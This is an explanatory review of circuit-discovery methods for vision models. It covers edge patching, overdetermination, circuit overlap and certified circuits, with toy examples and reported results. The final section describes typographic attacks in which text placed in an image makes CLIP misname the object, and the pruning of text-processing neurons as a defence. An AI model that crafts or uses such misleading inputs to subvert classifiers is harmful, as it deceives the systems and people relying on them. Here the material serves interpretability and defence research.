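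Vi-CD's search adapts ACDC, a method from language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC as repeatedly removing the edges with the smallest measured effect. Vi-CD starts with every edge in the circuit. It patches one edge, measures how much the score for the target class changes over 128 images of that class, and removes the edge if the change is below a threshold. It then tests the next edge in the model that remains. Żukowska and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class so that the final circuit keeps more than 80% of the model's performance.

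On ViT-B, the circuits reached close to perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or roughly 200 by the count above. The best competing method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. EAP, a simpler related method, did little better than removing edges at random. Results were similar on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

Both competitors come from work on language models and avoid patching the edges one by one. EAP (edge attribution patching) takes the difference between what an edge carries on the two images and multiplies it by the gradient of the output, while EAP-IG replaces that single gradient with integrated gradients. Their poor results suggest that these estimates are unreliable in vision transformers, where gradients are noisy. Vi-CD also has the advantage of measuring each edge after removing the earlier ones, whereas EAP and EAP-IG score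 all the edges in the intact model.

The accuracy figures come only from images of the target class. A zebra circuit therefore scores 100% if it makes the model answer "zebra" to every zebra photograph, even if the model would also answer "zebra" to a photograph of a horse. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and showing that the merged circuit can tell the classes apart without more training.

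The inpainted images also limit what the method can find. An edge that carries only information about the background has the same value in both runs, like the MLP block in the table, so patching it changes nothing and the program removes it. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for the object, not its surroundings. But a wolf circuit from Vi-CD would leave out the snow even if the model relied on it heavily. To find that dependence, a researcher would have to keep the wolf and change the snow.

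*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that testing every edge takes one run of the model per edge, while EAP needs only a small, fixed number of forward and backward passes. For ViT-B, Vi-CD needs at least 2,000 runs over the 128 images to find one circuit. Żukowska and colleagues describe the amount of computation as a practical limitation and leave the largest models to future work.

The nodes are still whole components, which is the main difficulty for the question about wheels and cars. Vi-CD can show that an edge from an attention head to an MLP block matters for recognising cars, but not which of the edge's features the MLP block uses. The feature circuits in the residual replacement paper come closer to showing this. Żukowska and colleagues themselves suggest combining the analysis of edges with an analysis of neurons.

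### When removing either input changes nothing

All these methods remove one thing at a time, or one group, and look for a change. Take a feature that rises with either of two inputs but can't exceed 1:

F = min(1, E₁ + E₂)

| E₁ | E₂ | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves F at 1. A researcher who tests them separately will conclude that F depends on neither, yet removing both takes F to 0. The gradients are also zero, because the inputs sum to 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either has no effect. In the previous section, ablation revealed a dependence that the gradient did not, but here neither gradients nor ablating one input at a time reveals it.

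Networks built from ReLUs can easily contain such a feature, since 1 − ReLU(1 − E₁ − E₂) gives the same values for inputs of zero or more. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a small network of this form to show that both removal and gradients can fail.

In the philosophy of causation, this is a case of overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which most intervention methods rely on. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. For example, if two children each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither caused it to break.

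How often this happens in vision models is unclear. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found that flat regions are common in an Inception network. As an image's brightness increased from zero to its normal level, the output levelled off by about 20% brightness for most images. This makes zero gradients a real concern, but it doesn't show that pairs of hidden features back each other up. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes how to construct two input features such that either one gives the same output as both, but this doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice.

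Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy in general is common. He expects several causes of one effect will usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

That seems plausible, but a threshold can still miss causes that partly add up. Suppose E₁ and E₂ are both 0.7. Their sum is 1.4, but F is capped at 1. Removing one input lowers F by 0.3, to 0.7, while removing both lowers it by 1. A program that keeps only inputs with an individual effect of at least 0.4 will discard both. Mueller makes the same general point that a threshold turns even continuous effects back into a yes-or-no judgment.

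### Backup routes and broken chains

A second input may also be inactive until the first one fails. Suppose a detector E₁ suppresses its own backup:

E₁ = x  
E₂ = ReLU(x − E₁)  
F = E₁ + E₂

At x = 1, E₁ is 1, E₂ is 0 and F is 1. If we set E₁ to zero and let the rest of the network recompute, E₂ rises to 1 and F stays at 1. If we instead hold E₂ at its original 0, as edge pruning does for neurons outside the circuit, F falls to 0. The choice between measuring total and direct effects can therefore determine whether an experiment finds any dependence. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller mentions attention heads in language models that take over when researchers ablate others. He considers preemption easier to handle than simultaneous causes, because researchers can remove the components they have already found and look for new ones that begin to matter.

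His other main concern is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but it would be odd to credit the boulder with saving the hiker, who would have survived without it. The same thing can happen in a network with no backup or second route:

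F = E₁ + E₂  
G = min(1, F)

With E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 2, F is 3 and G is 1. Removing E₁ lowers F to 2, so F depends on E₁. Removing F lowers G to 0, so G depends on F. But removing E₁ leaves G at 1, because F is still above the ceiling.

A diagram that links wheels to vehicle parts and vehicle parts to cars may therefore be correct at every link and still wrongly predict how removing the wheel feature affects the car feature. Mueller recommends treating each link, by default, as a claim about only the two features it connects, and separately testing pairs that are not directly linked. He makes an exception where all the influence has to pass through the middle feature and the first feature can set the middle feature's value.

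Mueller also warns against the opposite mistake of keeping only components whose removal changes the final output. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but their circuit contained nothing leading into it. Mueller ran the same method targeting that feature instead of the model's output, and found features leading into it for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. For vision models, this is a good reason to measure the car neuron itself when studying how it depends on wheel features.

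### Removing inputs together and restoring them separately

The obvious remedy for overdetermination is to remove inputs together as well as separately. A single number then captures how far the joint effect differs from the separate ones:

interaction = F(both) − F(only E₁) − F(only E₂) + F(neither)

For min(1, E₁ + E₂) this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For a plain sum it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A negative value means the inputs can partly replace each other, and a positive value means each input has more effect when the other is present.

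In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) extend this calculation to groups of up to six adjacent layers in language models. They deleted the part of the computation that appears only when all the layers in a group act together. In all 35 combinations of model and group size they tested, this worsened the models' predictions more than deleting a random quantity of the same size. Such interactions are evidently worth measuring, at least in language models.

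Components are hard to test together because there are so many combinations. Testing every combination of k components requires 2ᵏ runs, or 64 for six layers. The 2,000 edges of ViT-B form about two million pairs and many more groups of three. Mueller suggests building up a set one component at a time instead of trying every combination.

A much cheaper remedy is to run the experiment in both directions. The usual direction starts with the clean image and removes an input, which researchers call noising. In denoising, they start with the corrupted image, where both inputs are absent, and restore one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the ways in which inputs combine into three kinds: OR, where either input is enough; AND, where both are necessary; and simple addition. With inputs that are either 0 or 1, the two directions give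 these changes:

| How F combines its inputs | Remove E₁ when both are present | Restore E₁ when both are absent |
|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, E₁ + E₂) | No change | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| AND: ReLU(E₁ + E₂ − 1) | Falls from 1 to 0 | No change |
| Addition: E₁ + E₂ | Falls from 2 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |

Neither direction finds every input that matters, but together they find any that matters in any of these three ways. The directions in which an input shows up also identify the kind of combination. Mueller recommends a slightly more general version, in which researchers ablate a component where it is active and inject a high activation where it isn't.

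According to Chen and colleagues, most searches for circuits use only the first direction. Vi-CD does too, and because it removes edges one after another, it typically finds only one of the two inputs to an OR. It first tests the edge from E₁, finds no change and removes it. Removing the edge from E₂ then takes F to 0, so it keeps that one. The resulting circuit is faithful but lacks E₁, and testing the edges in the opposite order would have left out E₂ instead. Cutting the edge from E₂ in the full model would therefore not stop it from producing F, because E₁ is still connected there.

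Żukowska and colleagues found that repeated searches for the same class gave overlapping but not identical circuits, and they suggest that the model has several routes to the same answer. They may well be right, but the variation alone doesn't prove it, because different samples of images could also change which unimportant edges each search keeps.

Path-based scores offer another partial remedy. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, F rises for the first half of the path and then stays flat. The slope of F with respect to each input is 1 for half the path, so integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron with its value on a reference input and gives the same answer here. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) applies the integration to hidden neurons. A researcher using these scores would see that both inputs matter, but a score of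 0.5 for each doesn't distinguish an OR from an AND or from an ordinary sum in which each input contributes half.

### Choosing the replacement value

Every intervention replaces one value with another, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive, because the neuron outputs zero when its feature is absent. It is a poor choice for a component whose output is rarely near zero, such as an attention head that always adds a similar amount to the residual stream. Removing that amount may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the feature under study. Mueller writes that researchers generally don't consider zeroing principled unless zero is the component's default value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

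Using the component's average value avoids some of this disruption, but the average may be a value that never occurs. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, a combination of activations that the network never produces.

Removing a direction instead of a neuron can cause the same problem. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's two ReLU neurons output 2 and 1. The feature's strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so removing it subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves the neurons at 0.8 and −0.6. A ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, so the later layers receive an input that never occurred in training.

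Swapping the feature's value between two real images usually disrupts the model less. Bunnapradist did this in a student project, *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, using a ResNet-18 trained on three invented classes, each with its own pair of shapes and background colour. A search procedure learned which directions in the model's activations to swap for each property. Swapping background colour switched the model's answer to the intended class 95% of the time, compared with 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. Bunnapradist concludes that the model relied most on the background, which is plausible because the background alone identified the class. But the search optimised the directions to produce this switch, so the percentages also depend on how well the search worked.

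Patched values come from real images, but the combination may still be unrealistic, such as a picture of a car with the wheel activation of a banana. The result also depends on the second image. The invented car neuron falls from 1.0 to 0 if its wheel input takes the value from a photograph of a banana, where the wheel neuron is inactive. It stays at 1.0 if the value comes from a photograph of a truck, where the wheel neuron is at 2, as it is for the car. The first experiment shows that the car neuron uses wheels, and the second shows that wheels do not help it distinguish this car from this truck. Shrikumar and colleagues advise researchers to choose a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and sometimes to use several. For the car neuron, a banana, a truck and an empty road would each test a different dependence.

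## How to tell whether two features share a backbone

A researcher can look for a shared backbone between the car and truck features by finding a circuit for each and counting the components that appear in both. The usual score is intersection over union, or Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100 of them, the overlap is 100 / 300, or about 0.33, which looks low even though they share half their edges. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.6 means they share 75% of their edges, and 0.8 means they share 89%.

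The score also falls when one circuit is larger than the other. If the truck circuit contains all 100 edges of the car circuit and 300 more, the score is only 0.25. When circuits differ in size, it helps to report the share of the smaller circuit's edges that appear in the larger one, which is 100% here.

### What counts as a high overlap

Two circuits overlap a little even if a program picks their edges at random. Suppose each circuit keeps a fraction p of the model's edges. Any given edge ends up in both circuits with probability p², and in at least one of them with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore about

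p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.05. In the ViT-B graph of roughly 2,000 edges, that would be 20 common edges out of 380. The chance level rises quickly as circuits get larger:

| Share of the model that each circuit keeps | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 34% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.54 |

An overlap of 0.5 is about ten times the chance level for circuits that keep 10% of the model, but slightly below chance for circuits that keep 70%.

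Random circuits are a weak baseline, however. Some components matter to nearly everything a model does, so the circuits for any two features will probably overlap by more than chance. A better baseline is the overlap between the car circuit and the circuit for something unrelated, such as a teapot, found with the same method and number of images.

Overlap also has an upper limit, usually well below 1, because a program that searches for the car circuit twice, with different photographs of cars, will rarely return the same circuit. Suppose two such circuits overlap by 0.7, the car and teapot circuits by 0.3, and the car and truck circuits by 0.45. The raw score of 0.45 then puts the car and truck circuits (0.45 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3), or a bit more than a third, of the way from unrelated to identical.

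This second yardstick can change how we interpret a result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits for a single task in Pythia language models, using words from different frequency bands. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should answer "D". In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the edges, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.014. Circuits for different bands overlapped by 0.366, which is 26 times chance but means they share only about half their edges. However, two circuits for the same band overlapped by just 0.385, so most of the mismatch between bands would have appeared even if the band had stayed the same.

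### What a shared component can mean

Even with good measures, the overlap between two circuits can include components that aren't part of a shared backbone. The early layers are the most obvious source, since their general processing will appear in both a car circuit and a teapot circuit.

A researcher should therefore remove the neurons that do general processing before calculating the overlap. Suppose the car and truck circuits have 100 neurons each and share 60, for an overlap of 60 / 140, or 0.43. If 45 of those 60 also appear in the circuits for most other classes, removing them leaves 55 neurons in each circuit, 15 of them shared, and the overlap drops to 15 / 95, or 0.16. Ideally, the researcher would try several cutoffs for "most other classes", or at least report the overlap layer by layer.

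A component can also be in both circuits for unrelated reasons. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and to the fronts of cars, could easily belong to both a tabby circuit and a sports car circuit. It would count as shared in the overlap, although one circuit uses its response to cats and the other uses its response to cars. Edges have the same problem, because the output of one attention head can carry many features at once.

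Counting edges can also miss a shared backbone. Suppose a wheel neuron and a window neuron feed the car neuron, while the same wheel neuron and a cargo-bed neuron feed the truck neuron. The wheel-to-car and wheel-to-truck connections are different edges, so the two circuits have an edge overlap of 0. But the circuits share one of their five neurons, so their neuron overlap is 0.2. Neuron overlap is the better measure when a backbone branches right before the features of interest.

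### Overlap between circuits in vision models

Each image in the CatFish dataset combines pictures from two classes, so the circuits for two combinations that share a class should overlap. Rajaram and colleagues ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 25 tabby-pajama images and 25 tabby-joystick images. The two circuits shared five neurons across three layers, and the photographs that most strongly activated these neurons fit the tabby concept.

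Whether five shared neurons is a lot depends on the size of the circuits. In layers of 900 neurons, roughly the size of InceptionV1's last ones, two random sets of 50 would share 50 × 50 / 900 = 2.8 neurons on average, or about eight across three layers. Two random sets of five would share almost none. All five neurons respond to tabbies, which is better evidence than the count, since neurons shared by chance would respond to many different things. But it is not conclusive, because every image in both sets contained a tabby and the attribution score is higher for active neurons.

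Rajaram and colleagues also compared whole circuits. They took a circuit for a composite class, such as tabby-pajama, with 2k neurons per layer, and compared it with the merged tabby and pajama circuits, which had k neurons per layer each. They found that the two sets overlapped heavily and concluded that the model builds the class circuit directly out of the two concept circuits.

Like the loafer result, the high overlap is some evidence against dedicated detectors for whole combinations. Such detectors would have added many neurons to the class circuit that are in neither concept circuit. The overlap doesn't show how the model combines tabby and pajama, because the comparison looks only at which neurons are in each circuit and ignores the connections between them.

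Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD, which patches individual edges in vision transformers, to compare circuits for ordinary classes in OpenCLIP. The circuit for the Pembroke corgi shares substantially more edges with the circuit for the Cardigan corgi, a related breed, than with the circuits for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver circuit overlaps most with the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. The Pembroke circuit's overlap with the revolver and tench circuits is a suitable baseline because the same method found all these circuits in the same model. The two corgi circuits therefore very likely share something beyond general processing.

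For the upper limit, Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, with a different sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class overlapped by only 0.6 to 0.8. This is far above chance, but about one edge in nine still differs between runs at 0.8, and one in four at 0.6. About a third of all the edges found (34.5%) turned up in at least nine runs out of ten. This share is consistent with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 because edges that appear only occasionally accumulate over 20 runs. Suppose every circuit has 200 edges, of which 140 are always the same and the program draws the other 60 at random from a pool of 265. Two circuits will overlap by about 0.62, while the constant edges make up 140 / 405, or 35%, of all the edges found.

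Comparing classes by only their stable edges, the ones that appear in every run, leaves out much of the variation between runs. When Żukowska and colleagues did this, dog breeds still had more in common with one another than with unrelated classes. They also found that overlap between runs rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128, so circuits found with few images will look less related than they are. In their results, the edges leaving attention heads were much less stable than the rest.

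Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that distinguish two classes, using ten quite different classes, including church, chain saw and French horn. For every pair, most edges in the two-class circuit had also appeared in both single-class circuits. They take this to mean that the model reuses its class pathways to tell the classes apart. It also suggests that circuits for unrelated classes overlap heavily, although pooling many runs for each class makes it easier for an edge to count as shared. A high raw overlap between car and truck circuits in this model would therefore be weak evidence of a shared backbone.

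Researchers can also look for a backbone directly, by finding one earlier feature that feeds several later ones. The animal-face feature that Bozoukov found in InceptionV1 feeds three dog features in the next layer, one for fluffy white fur and two for legs. If the links are correct, researchers can tell that the three dog features share at least one input without calculating an overlap score.

It is a little odd for a leg feature to depend on a face feature, but one of Bozoukov's two procedures for finding links may explain it. The procedure removes all the activations at the position where the earlier feature is strongest, then looks for the later activations that change most. This removes every other feature at that position too, so a feature for fur or for an animal's body could have caused the change. To show that the face feature is a backbone for dogs in particular, you would also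 have to check that it doesn't affect cat and horse features just as strongly.

### Circuits that survive changes to the images

Comparing two circuits makes little sense if each would have looked different with a few other photographs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a way to limit this problem. The method works with any program that takes a set of images and returns a circuit:

1. Make a smaller set by deleting each image with a fixed probability.
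2. Run the program on what is left and note which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and reject it if its share is reliably below 1 − τ.
5. For all other components, abstain. They stay out of the circuit, but the method doesn't claim that they are irrelevant.

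Suppose that in 1,000 runs for crocodiles, the program selects a teeth neuron 990 times, a bird neuron 620 times and a sofa neuron 4 times. With τ = 0.95, the method keeps the teeth neuron, rejects the sofa neuron and abstains on the bird neuron.

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the image set, where an edit adds, removes or swaps one image. This number is the radius r:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

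To derive the formula, suppose the deletion probability is 0.9 and someone swaps one image for another. The new image is deleted in 90% of the runs, so the swap can change at most 10% of the votes. With r swaps, all the new images are deleted in a share 0.9ʳ of the runs, so the swaps can change at most 1 − 0.9ʳ of the votes. A component that starts with a share τ of the votes therefore keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − 0.9ʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving this for r gives the formula.

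For τ = 0.95, the result is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, which rounds down to 5. Five swaps can change at most 41% of the votes, so a component that starts with 95% of them keeps at least 54%. Six swaps could change 47%, which might leave it with 48%.

The argument guarantees that the majority stays on the same side. *Certified Circuits* claims something slightly stronger, that the certified circuit remains unchanged. But a component that falls from 95% to 54% would no longer pass the threshold of 0.95, so if someone repeated the procedure on the edited images, the method would abstain on it. The teeth neuron could therefore go from "in" to "undecided" within the radius, though not to "out".

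A higher deletion probability gives a larger radius but leaves fewer images for each run. The main vision experiments used 50 images per class, so deleting 90% would have left about five. The researchers chose a deletion probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20 images and gives a radius of only 1. With 1,000 images per class, they raised the radius to 59 and still obtained circuits that outperformed ordinary ones.

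To test the circuits, they set every neuron outside the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's own class. They used a ResNet-101 and circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, and tried circuits of different sizes. The best results on each dataset were:

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Neurons kept (ordinary → certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
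| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% → 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row. But a circuit that scores 94% on photographs where the full model scores 7% should raise suspicion. The test for a crocodile circuit contains only images labelled as crocodiles. If zeroing the other neurons removes most of the evidence for other classes, the model may output "crocodile" much more often, even for a photograph of a log. The scores show that the circuit contains enough to produce the right answer, but not that it recognises crocodiles better than the full model does.

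Some other details make the results less impressive. The ImageNet row uses the same images to find the circuits and to test them. The large gains also depend on the program's scoring rule. The table uses a rule based on relevance. With a rule based on activation, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 80% to 82%. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. For ImageNet-O, it isn't clear what a right answer would mean, since the objects belong to none of the classes.

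Averaging over many runs can't account for the whole improvement, and the strict threshold seems to contribute too. Certified circuits were clearly more accurate on all five datasets than circuits that kept every neuron selected in more than half of the 1,000 runs.

The certified circuit for the African crocodile kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds, and its accuracy reached 94%. For the digital watch, the method kept neurons for dials and watch faces but abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists. Presumably some of the photographs show a wrist and others don't, so whether the program kept those neurons depended on which photographs remained.

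This kind of voting can only remove cues that vary between photographs. If every photograph of a wolf showed snow, the snow neuron could receive nearly all the votes, and the method would accept it. That would be correct if the wolf feature really does use snow. But a component can be stable across photographs without being part of what makes an animal a wolf, and stability alone doesn't show that the model depends on it.

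Certification also raises the upper limit for overlap. When the researchers ran the procedure 40 times on the same images with different random deletions, the circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average, and by more than 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 from Vi-CD, because the images changed between Vi-CD runs. In a harder test, they searched for the circuits again on the shifted datasets. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did, although results on ImageNet-O varied widely for both.

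When looking for a backbone, the method's ability to abstain may be as useful as its guarantee. Suppose the method keeps a neuron in the car circuit. If it also keeps the neuron in the truck circuit, the neuron is a candidate for the backbone. If it rejects the neuron for trucks, the two circuits differ there. If it abstains, the comparison is undecided, whereas an ordinary overlap score would count the neuron as a difference. Certification adds little computing time because the program can calculate each image's scores once and reuse them. In the researchers' timing test, it took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary circuit.

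### When different circuits carry one mechanism

A perfectly stable program can still return only one of several valid circuits. As in the earlier OR example, the search may keep only one of two inputs that are each enough on their own. If it keeps E₁ for the car circuit and E₂ for the truck circuit, the circuits will have zero overlap at that point, even though both features use both inputs and share the same backbone.

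*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for the copying task in five Pythia models. They came from three searches in each model for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control condition. Circuits for the same band were slightly more alike than circuits for different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. A structural comparison alone would have suggested that the models copy rare and common words by partly different means.

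To test this, the researchers took the edges that appeared in the circuits for only one band. Alone, these edges gave an accuracy of 0%. The researchers then added them to a core of edges found in all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved. If the edges for rare words performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Instead, the added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, depending on the model. Only 1% to 2% of these supposedly specific edges reappeared in all three searches.

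The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges shared by most of the conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model except the smallest. The circuits therefore contained nearly the same working mechanism, even though some of their edges differed. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave broadly similar results.

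To check that the circuit tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations first confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit tests then detected the difference. This makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing.

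Nobody appears to have shown the same thing for a vision model. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation between Vi-CD's runs to redundancy in the model, which would fit the Pythia results, but they didn't test whether the different circuits can substitute for each other. One fairly straightforward test would be to find a zebra circuit from zoo photographs and another from photographs taken in the wild, then measure how well each works on the other's photographs. The language study compares whole heads and MLP blocks, so it can't rule out that different features inside the same components handle rare and common words.

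### Disabling the shared part

Overlap is therefore an unreliable test, because two circuits can share many components without sharing a backbone, or share few even though the model uses the same mechanism for both. A stronger test is to disable only the shared components and see what fails.

Suppose the car feature needs a wheel feature and a roof feature, while the truck feature needs the same wheel feature and a cargo-bed feature:

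car = ReLU(wheel + roof − 1)  
truck = ReLU(wheel + cargo bed − 1)

All the inputs are 1 when the part is in the photograph and 0 otherwise. A dog feature, which uses none of them, acts as a control. Measuring each feature on photographs of its own subject gives:

| What the researcher disables | Car feature | Truck feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared part (wheel) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
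| Car's own part (roof) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck's own part (cargo bed) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the main test. If the car and truck features fail while the dog feature still works, then cars and trucks share a backbone, meaning that both features depend on the shared part and most other features don't. If the dog feature also fails, the shared part probably belongs to general processing, or disabling it has damaged the network more broadly. One control feature is not enough, so a researcher should measure many, including some for similar objects, such as trains. It also helps to disable an equal number of equally active components elsewhere, because removing many active neurons could itself cause failures.

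If neither feature fails, the shared part may be unimportant, or a backup may have taken over. The remedies from the previous section, removing components together and denoising, apply here too.

The tests in the last two rows check whether the parts found in only one circuit matter only to that circuit's feature. If disabling the part found only in the car circuit leaves the car feature intact, the program may have included that part by accident. If disabling it harms the truck feature as much as the car feature, the part belongs to the backbone and the search for the truck circuit missed it. The edges that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found in only one band were close to this second case, since they helped the other bands almost as much as their own.

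Polysemantic neurons can still cause false positives in this test. If the shared part consists of neuron 4e:55, disabling it could harm both a tabby feature and a sports car feature, even though they are unrelated. To avoid this, a researcher would have to disable one direction or one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time.

The closest experiment in vision so far is the CatFish pruning from the previous section, which harmed only the classes that contained the pruned ingredient. A shared backbone should produce this pattern, but Rajaram and colleagues pruned the circuit for a single ingredient, not the intersection of two class circuits.

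CatFish would be a good place to run the full test. If we disable the five neurons shared by tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick, the model should do poorly on both classes but still recognise pajama-loafer. If we disable only the rest of the tabby-pajama circuit, the model should still detect the tabby and divide its probability among the tabby classes. If it could no longer detect the tabby, the five neurons would be only part of what the two classes share.

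## Tracing unwanted behaviour to the features behind it

Rajaram and colleagues begin their paper with three kinds of unwanted behaviour they would like to trace to its source. Skin-lesion classifiers have labelled images malignant when they contained a ruler (Narla and colleagues, 2018), a classifier has mistaken huskies for wolves because of the snow around them (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and models have learned gender and racial biases from their training data (Manresa-Yee and Ramis, 2022).

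Each example connects something in the input to a mistake in the output. A researcher can check this connection without looking inside the model, for instance by removing the ruler from a photograph and seeing whether the label changes. But to repair the model by editing it, the researcher also needs to know how the ruler affects the label inside the model.

Some of these problems are probably much easier to repair than others. A lesion classifier has no good use for rulers, so deleting every ruler feature should do no harm. Snow is harder because a general classifier has other uses for it, such as recognising skis. Gender may be the hardest case because the features that carry it, such as hair, clothing and face shape, often have legitimate uses too.

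### Where to make the cut

Suppose a classifier has a snow feature and calls a husky in the snow a wolf. The right edit depends on how snow reaches the answer:

| How snow reaches the answer | Edit that targets the problem | Edit that does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The "wolf" score adds up a wolf feature and the snow feature | Cut the connection from the snow feature to the score | Deleting the snow feature, because the model also needs it for skis |
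| The model computes the wolf feature from the snow feature | Cut the connection from the snow feature to the wolf feature | Cutting the connection from the wolf feature to the score, because the model can then no longer recognise wolves |
| A white-texture feature feeds both the snow feature, which leads to "wolf", and a white-fur feature | Cut the connection from the snow feature towards "wolf" | Deleting the white-texture feature, because the model also needs it for white dogs |

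These arrangements all produce the answer "wolf" for a husky in the snow, so the answer alone can't distinguish them. To tell the first two apart, a researcher can set the snow feature to zero and record both the wolf feature and the final score. If only the score falls, snow has its own path to the answer. If the wolf feature falls too, the model computes it from snow, and an edit at the last step won't undo snow's effect on it. A model can also use both paths, so cutting one leaves the other in place.

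Even a cut in the right place can do damage. Take this invented wolf feature:

wolf = ReLU(muzzle + snow − 1)

A real wolf has a muzzle value of 1 and a husky has 0.6. The last two columns show the wolf feature after cutting the connection from snow, first with the constant left at −1 and then with the constant changed to −0.7:

| Photograph | Muzzle | Snow | Intact | Snow cut | Snow cut, new constant |
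|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Husky in snow | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf on grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The cut removes the false alarm for the husky, but it also stops the feature from detecting any wolf. The muzzle alone could separate wolves from huskies, but training had set the constant for a sum that included snow. Some retraining after the edit would fix this, as long as it didn't teach the model to use snow again through other connections.

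### Text that overrides the picture

Most experiments of this kind in vision concern typographic attacks, in which text in an image makes a model name the text instead of the object. For example, CLIP may classify an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a label reading "iPod" to it. These attacks are convenient for research because it is easy to add text to a photograph without changing the rest.

Rajaram and colleagues had CLIP label traffic lights as red or green. When they added text naming the opposite colour, its accuracy was 3%. To find the neurons that process the text, they ran Cross-Layer Attribution, apparently on 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written across them in random sizes, colours and positions. Disabling these neurons with circuit pruning raised accuracy on the traffic light photographs with misleading text to 87%.

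With only two possible answers, a model that didn't use the image would get about 50%. General damage to CLIP could therefore explain a rise from 3% to 50%, but not to 87%, so the pruned model must still have had access to the lamp's colour. This also bears on the question of a shared backbone. At the layer of the edit, the neurons that carry the text must be largely separate from those that carry the lamp's colour, because otherwise pruning would have removed both.

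The 87%, however, comes from one setting in a search over three layers and many circuit sizes. Rajaram and colleagues say that this setting pruned only 6% of the edges in one layer, but if that figure counts connections between pairs of pruned neurons, the edit removed about a quarter of the neurons on each side, since 0.25 × 0.25 is about 0.06. They describe the damage as minimal but don't give the accuracy on traffic lights without text. They also don't report the effect of pruning the same number of random neurons.

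It is also unclear how much the circuit added beyond single-neuron analysis. Researchers had earlier defended models by using MILAN's descriptions to find and remove every neuron that seemed to respond to text. Rajaram and colleagues call their method more efficient because it needs only 50 images, but they don't compare the two on the same attacks. Since circuit pruning mostly tests neurons rather than connections, a good list of text neurons might have worked just as well.

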